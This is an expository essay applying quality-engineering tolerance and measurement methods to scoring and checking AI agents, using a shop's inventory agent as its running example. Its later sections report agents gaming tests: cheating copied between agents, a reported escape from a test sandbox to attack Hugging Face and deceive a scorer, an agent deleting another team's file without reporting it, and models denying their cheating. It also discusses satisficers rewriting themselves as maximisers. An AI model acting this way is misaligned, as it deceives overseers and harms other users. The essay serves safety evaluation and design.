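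These are the first two patterns in the table, so the San Diego tubes should have caused about three times the loss. Warner's figure is about twelve times, which would require the San Diego average to be off target as well. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence. None of these accounts gives the number of customers or the method used to measure their preferences, and the factories may have differed in other ways. Even if the story is accurate, two averages can't show that loss grows with the square of the deviation.

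In a similar story, Ford and Mazda made transmissions to the same design. Warner found the story in a 1988 textbook by Ross, which cites Ford. Mazda's parts had about half the standard deviation of Ford's, so they would cause a quarter of the loss if both were centred on the target. Mazda had bought a more expensive grinder and recovered the cost through fewer warranty claims. This account is still second-hand, but it at least includes a cost and a saving.

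Rip Stauffer, who worked at Ford in the 1970s, gave a first-hand account of shop practice in a comment on Levinson's *Understanding the Taguchi Loss Function* (2024). Workers set their machines near the upper limit, let tool wear carry the parts towards the lower limit for about an hour, then reset the machines. A steady drift like this spreads parts evenly over the band, as in the first row of the table. One day the workers deliberately assembled parts from the loosest ends of their bands. The result sounded "like a washing machine full of bolts" and seized after about 40 seconds.

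Stauffer told the story to dispute Levinson's remark that stack-up shouldn't be a problem when every part is within specification. The failed assembly suggests that the designers hadn't set these limits by worst-case stacking, which would have allowed for even a deliberately chosen combination of parts.

### Rules for a whole batch

Engineers can keep their limits and still reward results near the target. A common measure of a process is the capability index Cp, which is the width of the band divided by six standard deviations, or T/(3σ) for limits of ±T. Cp ignores where the results are centered. The agent that always stops at 410 has an infinite Cp because its results have no spread.

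The index Cpm corrects this by replacing the standard deviation with the root mean square (RMS) deviation from the target:

Cpm = T / (3√(σ² + (μ − m)²))

The bell curve in the table has a Cpm of 1, the even spread 0.58 and the agent at 410 0.37. The expression under the root also determines Taguchi's average loss, which therefore equals A/(9Cpm²). Requiring a Cpm of at least 1 limits the average loss to $111 a week.

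Inertial tolerancing applies the same idea to the specification. The designer specifies the largest RMS deviation from the target that a batch may have, instead of limits for each part. The further a batch's average is from the target, the less its parts may vary. If the shop allows an RMS deviation of 33.3 units over a year, an agent whose average is 20 units too low can have a standard deviation of at most 26.7.

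This helps with the habitual errors that made RSS stacking too optimistic. With a tolerance of 40 units each, the shop's four contributions could add up to 160 if every error were habitual. If the shop instead limits each contribution's RMS deviation to 13.3 units, the value for a centered bell curve with three standard deviations equal to 40, four habitual errors can add up to no more than 53. If each deviation is partly habitual and partly random, the total offset plus three standard deviations is 96 units in the worst mixture, which is within the limit of 100. The random parts must be independent, but the shop no longer has to guess how large the habitual parts are.

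An RMS limit, like a requirement on the mean, can still be met despite one very bad week. The shop's stock could drop to 300 in one week of a 52-week year and still meet the RMS limit of 33.3, provided it stayed within 18 units of the target in the other 51 weeks.

### What critics say about the square

Levinson calls the quadratic a one-size-fits-all model, for use when nobody has a probability model of the characteristic. A gap in the derivation supports this complaint. The Taylor series justifies the square only for small deviations, but engineers calculate k from the cost at the limit, the largest deviation they accept. That k is also right for small deviations only if the loss is quadratic all the way to the limit.

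Suppose the shop's true loss grows with the fourth power of the deviation. This loss is also zero at 500 units and $1,000 at either limit, so it fits everything the shop knows, but a count of 450 costs $62.50 instead of $250. If the shop's stock follows the bell curve in the table, better forecasting software that halves the standard deviation would save about $4,300 a year under the quadratic loss and about $1,800 under the fourth-power loss. At $3,000 a year, the software is worth buying under the first loss but not the second. Levinson likewise warns that without substantial variation, the quadratic is too pessimistic and may lead to excessive costs.

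Taguchi's formula for qualities that should be as large as possible, k/y², depends even more on its assumed shape. Maghsoodloo and colleagues use it to compare cables from two suppliers. All the cables in both samples meet the minimum strength of 1,400 pounds per square inch, so a pass/fail check shows no difference between the suppliers. A cable that only just meets the minimum causes a loss of $5,000, and the average loss per cable is $3,855 for one supplier and $2,701 for the other. The second supplier's cables are stronger, so it is reasonable to rank them higher. But the formula also assigns a loss of $1,250 to a cable twice as strong as required, which may well never break.

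Even if the shape is right, k is hard to know. Hoffenson, Dagman and Söderberg (2015) observe that designers rarely base the variation they allow on a quantitative understanding of how customers perceive it. If a company chose its limit by judgement or habit, it may not know what a result at that limit costs. Perona (1998), in *Manufacturing conformity assessment through Taguchi's quality loss function*, prefers the quadratic to counting defects, but says companies must still solve a number of problems before they can use it fully in their cost reports. An error in k matters when the shop has to decide how much to spend on improvement. It does less harm when the shop is only comparing two patterns of results, because an even spread costs three times as much as the bell curve for any k.

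Losses may also differ on the two sides of the target. Kros and Mastrangelo (1998), in *Impact of Nonquadratic Loss in the Taguchi Design Methodology*, give the examples of filling a container and prescribing a medicine, where too much and too little generally do different amounts of harm. Pattipati handles this by giving each side its own k. Suppose the shop loses $1,000 at 400 units but only $250 at 600, since it can sell extra stock later. With the bell curve's standard deviation of 33.3, the average loss is lowest when the shop aims for about 518 units. Aiming there instead of at 500 cuts the average loss from $69 to $52. The machinists who leave extra metal on a part make a similar choice.

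Kros and Mastrangelo also mention "insensitive" loss functions, for cases where small deviations don't matter. The Sony story may be such a case, because Warner says an untrained viewer looking at one television can't tell whether its color is on target or near the limit. Warner thinks viewers notice something unconsciously, but offers no measurements.

Taguchi's statistical methods have drawn more criticism than the loss function. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, an appendix to a textbook on experiments, calls the philosophy sound but the methods unnecessarily complicated, inefficient and sometimes ineffective. Taguchi maximized a signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(μ²/σ²), instead of minimizing the loss directly, and corrected the average afterwards. Pattipati points out that such ratios don't always correspond to the quadratic loss. If the shop scored its agent by this ratio, the agent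 could gain 6 points by doubling the average stock to 1,000 units with the same spread, even though that would overfill the building.

### When a plain limit is the better model

Some losses jump at a limit. The supplier's van holds 300 units, so unit 301 stays behind. An order of 200 units doesn't fit the van any better than one of 290. A loss that grew with distance from an "ideal" load would distort the agent's orders without making delivery any easier. Legal limits often work the same way, since a company that is barely within the law pays no fine.

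A plain limit is also enough when the designer has made the rest of the system work for every value in the band. Worst-case stacking does this for parts, and Toyota's teams did it with the ranges they promised each other. A penalty for leaving the center would have reduced the teams' freedom. A graded loss is more useful when the harm grows gradually or when deviations accumulate in later steps.

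A company that has only pass/fail gauges would need new instruments to calculate a graded loss, so it should first check whether the savings would cover the cost of the instruments.

### A score with a limit and a slope

The shop's stock has both kinds of cost. Storage bills and occasional lost sales grow gradually, but an empty shelf may send regular customers elsewhere for good. A suitable score for its agent is therefore a hard limit with a graded loss inside it:

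- If the stock is between 400 and 600, the loss is 0.1 × (stock − 500)² dollars.
- If the stock is outside the band, the week counts as a failure, which the shop records separately.

The separate record prevents the agent from offsetting a disaster with good weeks. Under the quadratic loss alone, a week at 300 units costs $4,000, the same as 16 weeks at 450. An agent that minimized the average loss might accept one week at 300 to avoid 16 at 450, even if the shop's owner never would. The shop also has to state how often it will tolerate a failure, for example once a year.

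The graded part gives the agent a reason to prefer 500 units to 410, even if something else, such as a lower storage bill, favors the edge of the band. It also gives the agent something to optimize again, which a plain band was supposed to avoid. The possible gain is limited because the loss can't fall below zero, and the gain shrinks quickly near the target. Moving from 410 to 500 saves $810 a week, while moving from 497 to 500 saves 90 cents. But an agent that ignored the cost of its own actions would still pay for a special delivery of three units to get from 497 to 500.

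The shop can prevent this by including the cost of a correction in the score. If a special delivery or a return costs $160, correcting the stock pays only when it is more than 40 units from the target, because 0.1 × 40² = 160. The agent should therefore leave the stock alone between 460 and 540 units until the next regular order. If the shop can't estimate what a correction costs, it can instead set the loss to zero for deviations from 500 that are too small for anyone in the shop to notice.

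## How can anyone tell that a result is inside the limits?

The agent's score depends on the shop's stock count, and the staff have already overlooked ten units once. Somebody has to check whether results are within their limits, and every check takes time or money and has some error.

### Gauging every part or measuring a few

Checking every part with a pass/fail gauge catches bad parts that a sample would miss. Measuring a sample costs more per part, but it shows where results fall within the limits and whether they are shifting.

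Suppose the shop's stock follows a bell curve around 500 units with a standard deviation of 33.3, and then the supplier's habits change and the average rises to 530. The stock now exceeds 600 about once in 56 weeks. If the shop records only whether each week passed, it will take about a year to see the first sign of the change. If it records the weekly counts, it can average nine of them. That average has a standard deviation of 11 units, so a shift of 30 would be noticeable after about two months.

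AI developers use both kinds of check. They can automatically test every piece of code an agent writes, and the code either passes or fails. Reading the full record of what the agent did takes much longer, but it can reveal that the agent is passing by ever smaller margins, or in ways nobody wanted. A team can test everything automatically and closely read a random sample of the records.

### Capability indices

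Because the capability index Cp takes no account of where the results are centered, engineers also use Cpk, which depends on the distance from the average to the nearer limit:

Cpk = min(L₂ − μ, μ − L₁) / (3σ)

L₁ and L₂ are again the lower and upper limits. When the shop's average is 500, both indices are 1. When the average moves to 530, Cp is still 1 but Cpk falls to 70/100, or 0.7. Unlike Cpm, Cpk doesn't measure closeness to the target. An agent that holds the stock at 410 with a standard deviation of one unit has an excellent Cpk of 3.3.

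Both indices are reliable only if the process keeps behaving as it has. Suppose the stock stays near 560 for half a year and near 440 for the next half, with a standard deviation of 10 in both halves. Over the whole year the average is 500, the standard deviation is 61 and Cpk is 0.55. If the stock followed a stable bell curve, that Cpk would mean a failure about every ten weeks, but this shop has almost none. The first half-year alone gives a comfortable Cpk of 1.33, but that doesn't help predict the jump to 440 or where the stock will go next. So engineers look at a control chart first and calculate the index only if the process is stable.

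An AI agent can suddenly become unstable if its provider replaces the model it runs on. This is like installing a new machine in a factory, and an index calculated for the old model may not apply to the new one.

Even a stable process needs a fair number of measurements. If 30 weekly counts give a Cpk of 1, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. A centered process would fail about once every 28 weeks at 0.7 and about once every 10,000 weeks at 1.3.

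### When the gauge is wrong too

So far we have treated the counts as if they were the true stock. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international organization for legal metrology, covers checks where the true value is never known exactly. It expresses the doubt about a measured value as a standard uncertainty, u, which works like a standard deviation. Doubling it gives the expanded uncertainty, U = 2u. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value is within U of the measured one about 95% of the time.

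The simplest rule is to ignore this doubt and accept any result that measures inside the limits. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the customer both bear the risk of a wrong decision. When a value measures exactly at a limit, the decision is wrong about half the time.

The alternative is a guard band, a strip inside each limit where the inspector rejects results because measurement error could hide a failure. If the shop's real stock must stay between 400 and 600 units and its count is uncertain by 20, the shop should accept only counts from 420 to 580.

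The exact width depends on what "uncertain by 20 units" means. If 20 is the expanded uncertainty, the standard uncertainty u is 10, and at a count of 420 there is a 2.3% chance that the real stock is below 400. A guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty was the default in ISO's standard for checking parts against their limits until 2017. The current edition, which ISO confirmed in 2023, requires a 95% probability that the true value is inside the limits. When the uncertainty is small compared with the band, this takes a guard band of 1.65u, so the shop could accept counts from 417 to 583. ISO made the change because the old rule could be stricter than intended, which raised production costs unnecessarily. But if the 20 units are a standard uncertainty, the new rule gives a guard band of 33, and the shop should accept only counts from 433 to 567.

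A guard band can also lie outside the limit when the inspector wants clear evidence of a violation before acting. OIML's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar measures at least 107 km/h.

ISO's default is that uncertainty counts against whoever does the measuring. If the count is 410, a shop can't prove that its stock is inside the band, which would take a count of at least 417, and a customer can't prove that the stock is outside it, which would take 383 or less. If AI evaluators adopted the same principle, a developer claiming that an agent meets a requirement would need a result that passes by a margin, and a regulator claiming that it doesn't would need one that fails by a margin, so both would gain from a better measurement.

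### The cost of rejecting good results

For a given instrument, a wider guard band lets fewer bad items through but rejects more good ones. OIML works through the case of a factory that makes resistors with limits of 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms. The factory's meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohm, and it uses a narrow guard band of 0.02 ohm. Out of 100 resistors, this happens on average:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
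|---|---|---|
| 90 good resistors | 83 | 7 |
| 10 bad resistors | 1 | 9 |

The inspection cuts the share of bad resistors among those the factory ships from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of the 16 resistors it rejects are good. In another of OIML's examples, a maker of ball bearings wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection. To achieve that, it has to lower its acceptance limit from 2.0 to 1.7 micrometers and throw away good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of its output. OIML treats the choice between passing bad parts and rejecting good ones as a business or policy decision.

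The balance also depends on how often the process fails. With the bell curve around 500, the shop's real stock leaves its band in 0.27% of weeks. If u is 10 and the shop accepts only 420 to 580, it will reject about 2.1% of weeks, so roughly seven out of eight rejections will be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a rejection only leads to a second count, but a rejection would be a poor reason to shut the agent down.

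Counting again helps if the errors are independent. Averaging four counts, for example, halves the random part of the uncertainty. Recounting doesn't correct an error that every count shares, such as overlooking the same ten units in a back room. OIML's method assumes that the inspectors have already corrected for every significant shared error that they know about.

### How many clean runs are enough?

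For an AI agent, the cheapest evidence is often a series of test runs, each of which either passes or fails. Suppose every run has the same chance p of failing and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. To show that at least 99.73% of results are inside the limits, the proportion that root-sum-square stacking assumes, a team needs about 1,100 clean runs. At one run a week, the shop would need 21 years.

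If one run fails, the team needs about 1,760 runs in total. It can't discard the failure and start counting again, because anybody who restarts often enough will eventually get a series with no failures.

Using measured values can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If 30 weekly counts average 500 with a standard deviation of no more than about 25, the shop can be 95% confident that at least 99.73% of weeks are inside the band. But this holds only if the process is stable and the bell curve fits the counts even far from the average, where Scholz warned against trusting it. The conclusion from 1,100 clean runs doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

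The shop could also simulate 1,100 weeks in an afternoon, but the bound would then apply to the simulated shop. If the simulation has no holidays, a clean series would not show whether results stay inside the limits during holiday weeks.

Both methods depend on independent runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, and finds that agents copy cheating from each other. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Runs in which agents can see each other's work are therefore not independent. If 1,100 runs come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, they count as only 110 runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.27% to 2.7%.

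### AI graders as gauges

Someone also has to check whether the agent cheated in each run. Few teams can read thousands of long records, so they often use another AI model as the gauge. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and AI graders can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking.

A grader can give different marks to the same work, and its marks can differ from those of experts. The first problem is like the random error of the stock count. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100, and a grader's repeated marks for the same work have a standard deviation of 4. Under ISO's default rule, the team should accept only work with a mark of at least 76.6. Averaging several marks would allow a narrower guard band, but it won't help if the grader consistently marks five points higher than experts do. The team has to measure that difference on work the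 experts have also marked, and subtract it from the grader's marks.

Yes/no verdicts have two error rates. Let a be the share of real failures that the grader misses, and b the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the share of runs it flags is

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For example, with p = 1%, a = 20% and b = 2%, the grader flags 2.8% of runs, nearly three times the true failure rate, and about 70% of the flagged runs are clean.

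In a study of cheating on AI tests, NIST, the US standards agency, dealt with false alarms by having people confirm every case it reported. In the example, this would reduce the figure from 2.8% to 0.8%, which is below the true 1% because nobody reviews the cases the grader missed. NIST therefore presents its figures as what its tool detected, not as absolute rates for any model.

Evaluators need known failures to measure how much a grader misses. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and still describes its results as lower bounds.

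The rule of 3/n applies to the grader as well. If the grader catches all of 30 known cases, its miss rate could still be 10%. The true rate may be even higher, because the known cases are the ones people found, and subtle cheating may escape both people and the grader. Misses also increase the number of clean runs a team needs. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures, showing 99.73% conformance takes about 1,390 apparently clean runs instead of 1,100.

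Efroni avoids much of this problem by building the gauge into the task. Each test contains a planted opportunity to cheat, and the environment automatically detects whether the agent used it. This check is reliable for the planted opportunity, but not for kinds of cheating the designers didn't anticipate.

### A part does not act on its gauge

OIML's calculations treat measurement error as a property of the measuring system. The meter's design and calibration, and conditions such as temperature, determine how far a reading may be from the true resistance. The resistor affects the reading only through its actual resistance, and it has no incentive to pass.

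An AI agent may be able to change the record people use to judge it, or report a success that never happened. A guard band doesn't protect against this. It works because honest errors are usually small, so if the count is 500, the real stock is almost certainly between 400 and 600. A false entry of 500 would pass even if the shop narrowed its acceptance range to 499–501.

This has happened in practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped their closed test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

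The best public comparison of how often agents cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

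The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published it for 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
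| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but small differences in rank mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly spans the range from GPT-6.2 Sol's score to Gemini 4 Neon's. Models from the same company also differ widely, so a buyer has to check the particular version, and again after an upgrade.

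An average over scenarios can hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. If the shop's task resembles that one scenario, the first model is useless to the shop, but the second may be tolerable with checks. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps a buyer see where a model cheats.

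Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so the shop's agent might cheat more or less often. But even the lowest rate, 0.8%, is about three times the 0.27% failure rate that the shop's plan allows for all causes.

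### Who keeps the record

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on UK AISI's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five took banned shortcuts without being prompted to. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, so relying on their answers would miss most of the cases.

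The measured quantity should therefore come from a record that the agent can't alter, much as Google's error budget relies on a neutral monitoring system. In the shop, staff could count the stock and record it in a system that the agent can read to plan its orders but can't edit. The agent's own reports can help explain a bad week, as long as nobody uses them to decide whether the week was bad.

The shop can also compare records from different sources. The last count, plus the deliveries on the supplier's invoices, minus the sales on the till, should equal the new count. If each count has a standard uncertainty of 10 units and the invoices and till are accurate, the difference between the expected count and the new one has a standard uncertainty of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 units. A difference of more than twice that, about 28 units, is a reason to investigate. The cause could be theft, a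 miscount or the agent.

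## Does a range stop an agent from maximising?

A stock record that the agent can't edit makes it harder for the agent to fake a result inside the limits. The agent still decides how to get inside them and how much effort to spend. A range is meant to let an agent stop once a result is good enough, but whether it stops depends on how it chooses between actions.

### Simon's good-enough choice

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a decision-maker who knows the value of every possible outcome and calculates which action leads to the best one. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people can do these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a simpler payoff of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers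 of $16,000 and $25,000 then both score 1, even though the second is better. Simon's answer to this objection was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

With these payoffs, the decision-maker lists the satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all on the list. The search ends with the first such action, because further information could not lead to a better choice. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. There were about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

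Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a later paper, which also touched on inventory control, the shop's problem, according to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015). If daily sales were certain to stay within a known range, Simon's decision-maker could place the first order it thought of that would keep the stock within its limits for every value in that range. But real sales have no guaranteed maximum. If every order has even a one-in-a-million chance of failing, none passes Simon's test, and the agent needs a way to compare probabilities.

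### The last one percent

One way is to keep the scores of 1 and 0 and take their average. If X is the stock at the next count, then

expected score = 1 × P(400 ≤ X ≤ 600) + 0 × P(X outside the band) = P(400 ≤ X ≤ 600)

An agent that maximises its expected score therefore maximises the probability of being inside the band. Even when that probability is 99%, the agent can raise its score by taking more precautions. A second count might reveal an error in time to correct it, a sensor on every shelf might catch what both counts missed, and a private warehouse would protect against late deliveries. Each precaution adds less than the one before, but the probability never reaches 1, and the score includes no penalty for the effort.

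The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. When it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to check with. Asking for a number within a range doesn't solve the problem, because the AI still has some doubt about whether the total is in the range, and the upper limit on paperclips doesn't limit how much it checks.

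The argument depends on assumptions about the agent as well as the goal. It assumes that the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, however small the gain. It also assumes that the agent can do things like buy sensors, and that the score leaves out what they cost. If the shop's agent can only choose the size of the order, it maximises the probability by aiming for the middle of the band, which is what the shop wants.

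An agent with wider powers will stop adding precautions early if its score includes what they cost. Suppose a week outside the band costs $1,000. Once the agent has a 99% chance of staying inside the band each week, the remaining failures cost an average of $10 a week, so no further precaution is worth more than that. But the agent still has no reason to avoid harms the shop left out of the score, such as lost goodwill among staff who have to keep recounting.

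### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Another option is to build an agent that doesn't seek the highest score. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a set level. If the level is nine paperclips, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten.

Armstrong argued that a satisficer could still be as dangerous as a maximiser if it can change its own program. By definition, a maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's in the same situation. Becoming a maximiser is therefore one way for a satisficer to reach its required level, and it may be simpler than working out a complicated plan if the agent can easily rewrite itself.

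This shows that becoming a maximiser would be acceptable to the agent, but not that the agent would prefer it. Readers of the post pointed out that an agent that has already reached its target level has no reason to change. A satisficer is indifferent between actions that are good enough, so its behaviour depends on a tie-breaking rule that the definition doesn't include.

One reader described a case in which the agent does have to change. A contestant on a game show needs an expected prize of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, but gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected prize of nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss. The example works only because she judges each decision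 separately. If she could commit to a whole plan at the start, she could plan to refuse the nine.

These arguments are about reaching a minimum. An agent with a band has a reason not to become a stock maximiser, which would soon push the shop's stock above 600 units. It could still become an agent that maximises the probability of being inside the band. When a reader suggested a band-shaped score, Armstrong replied that an agent with such a score is already a maximiser of a score with an upper bound.

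Armstrong also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected score above the level permanently. Such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the level, because its expected score can't fall if it never receives new information. For example, an agent that had to stay 99% sure the shop's stock was in the band could stop reading the stock counts.

### Parts deviate by chance, agents by choice

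An agent that accepts any result in the range still has to aim for some point within it. There is no advantage in making a shaft as thin as its tolerance allows, but an agent may have a second instruction that gives it a reason to favour one end of the range.

Suppose the shop's agent may miss the band in 1% of weeks and has also been told to save on storage. If the stock has a standard deviation of 33.3 units, the agent can aim for an average as low as about 478, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the lower limit. If better forecasts reduce the standard deviation to 10, it can aim for 423. The agent uses the extra precision to move its average closer to the limit, whereas a more precise machine usually makes parts closer to the target.

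The effect is worse when several agents have the same incentive. Suppose a chain has four such shops and its head office relies on a total stock of 2,000 units. Root-sum-square stacking gives the total a tolerance of 200. If all four agents hold their stock at 410 to save on storage, every shop is within its limits, but the total is only 1,640. If the shops' deviations were random, independent and centered, a total that low would occur about once in 30 million weeks. With a shared incentive, it can happen every week, even if the agents never communicate.

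The graded loss from the shop's earlier score reduces this pull. If each unit removed from stock saves $2 a week and the loss is 0.1 × (stock − 500)² dollars, the agent should aim for 490. Below that, removing another unit adds more to the loss than it saves. The agent would aim for 410 only if each unit removed saved $18.

### Telling the agent when to stop

The shop can also put a threshold on the probability, asking the agent to be inside the band in at least 99% of weeks and giving it no credit for doing better. Reverdy and colleagues study a similar rule in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The options could be suppliers whose reliability the shop learns only by ordering from them. Under the rule, the agent needs to be sufficiently confident that it has found a good enough option.

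An agent that wants the very best option has to keep trying the others from time to time, since one of them might be better than it looks. With a confidence threshold, the agent can stop exploring after a finite number of trials. The number it needs grows roughly in proportion to

log(1/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong choice and ε is how far the chosen option may fall short of the best. Reducing δ from 5% to 1% takes about 54% more trials. Every further tenfold reduction adds the same number of trials again, so complete certainty would take infinitely many.

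A threshold on the probability removes the reward for endless checking, but it doesn't rule out extreme plans, since buying the supplier might also keep the stock in the band 99% of the time. The shop therefore has to limit the agent's means too, for instance to two counts a week, approved suppliers and $200 for precautions. Such explicit limits only cover the side effects that somebody has thought of. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give their agent a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set, and use the freedom this leaves to favor cautious actions.

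### Quantilizers

An agent can guard against harms that nobody has listed by staying close to what people already do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor for such an agent, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

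An action a in that top fraction therefore has probability

Q(a) = γ(a)/q

and actions below the cut-off have probability 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution.

The safety guarantee follows directly. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know c, but it must never be negative. Then

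Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so with q = 0.1 it is at most ten times as large.

Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 orders that its managers placed in similar weeks. One of these orders would do $50,000 of damage that the agent's score doesn't include, perhaps by taking stock that a hospital needed. In the worst case, this order also gets the highest score.

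| How the agent chooses | Chance of the harmful order | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a random past order | 0.1% | $50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | $500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Takes the highest-scoring order | 100% | $50,000 |

If the harmful order isn't among the top 100, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 never places it. It also never does anything that isn't in the records, such as buying the supplier. MIRI uses this property to answer the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Handing the task to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer avoids doing so if its base distribution makes that very unlikely.

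Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If all the harm could come from any single action, a rule can guarantee at most 1/q times the base harm only if it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor of 1/q.

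Quantilizers also work well with a band. Suppose 40% of the managers' past orders would keep the stock inside its limits with at least 99% probability. If the agent picks one of these orders at random, then by the same proof, its expected harm is at most 2.5 times (1/0.4) that of the managers. A wider band lowers this limit because more past orders qualify. If fewer than a tenth qualify, the agent could ask a manager instead.

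An approximate quantilizer is easy to build, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The agent can draw ten past orders at random and place the one with the highest score. An order must be among the ten to be placed, and its chance of being among them is at most ten times its chance of being picked in a single draw. The tenfold bound on harm therefore still holds.

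### When the guarantee is weak

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the managers' orders already do a lot of hidden harm, ten times as much could be a disaster. A quantilizer can also lose the hidden benefits of good behavior. For example, the managers may place small regular orders that keep a local supplier in business, but the agent's score counts only the shop's stock.

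Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than copying the base distribution. If the hidden effects are never positive and reduce true performance by at most k on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. Copying the base distribution guarantees that distribution's expected score minus k. In the shop, k is $50, so with q = 0.1 the quantilizer must beat copying by more than $450 an order in expected visible score to have the better guarantee. If a week outside the band costs $1,000, that is possible only if the managers miss the band in more than 45% of weeks, so copying has the better guarantee when the managers are reasonably competent.

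If the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but the possible harm has a limit, either imitation or plain maximisation guarantees more than a quantilizer does.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to get over a hill quickly, but it scored points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human plays.

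Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. The maximising robot, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and at pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. One possible reason is that the agents learned from limited samples of human play and could only approximate the distribution that the theory assumes.

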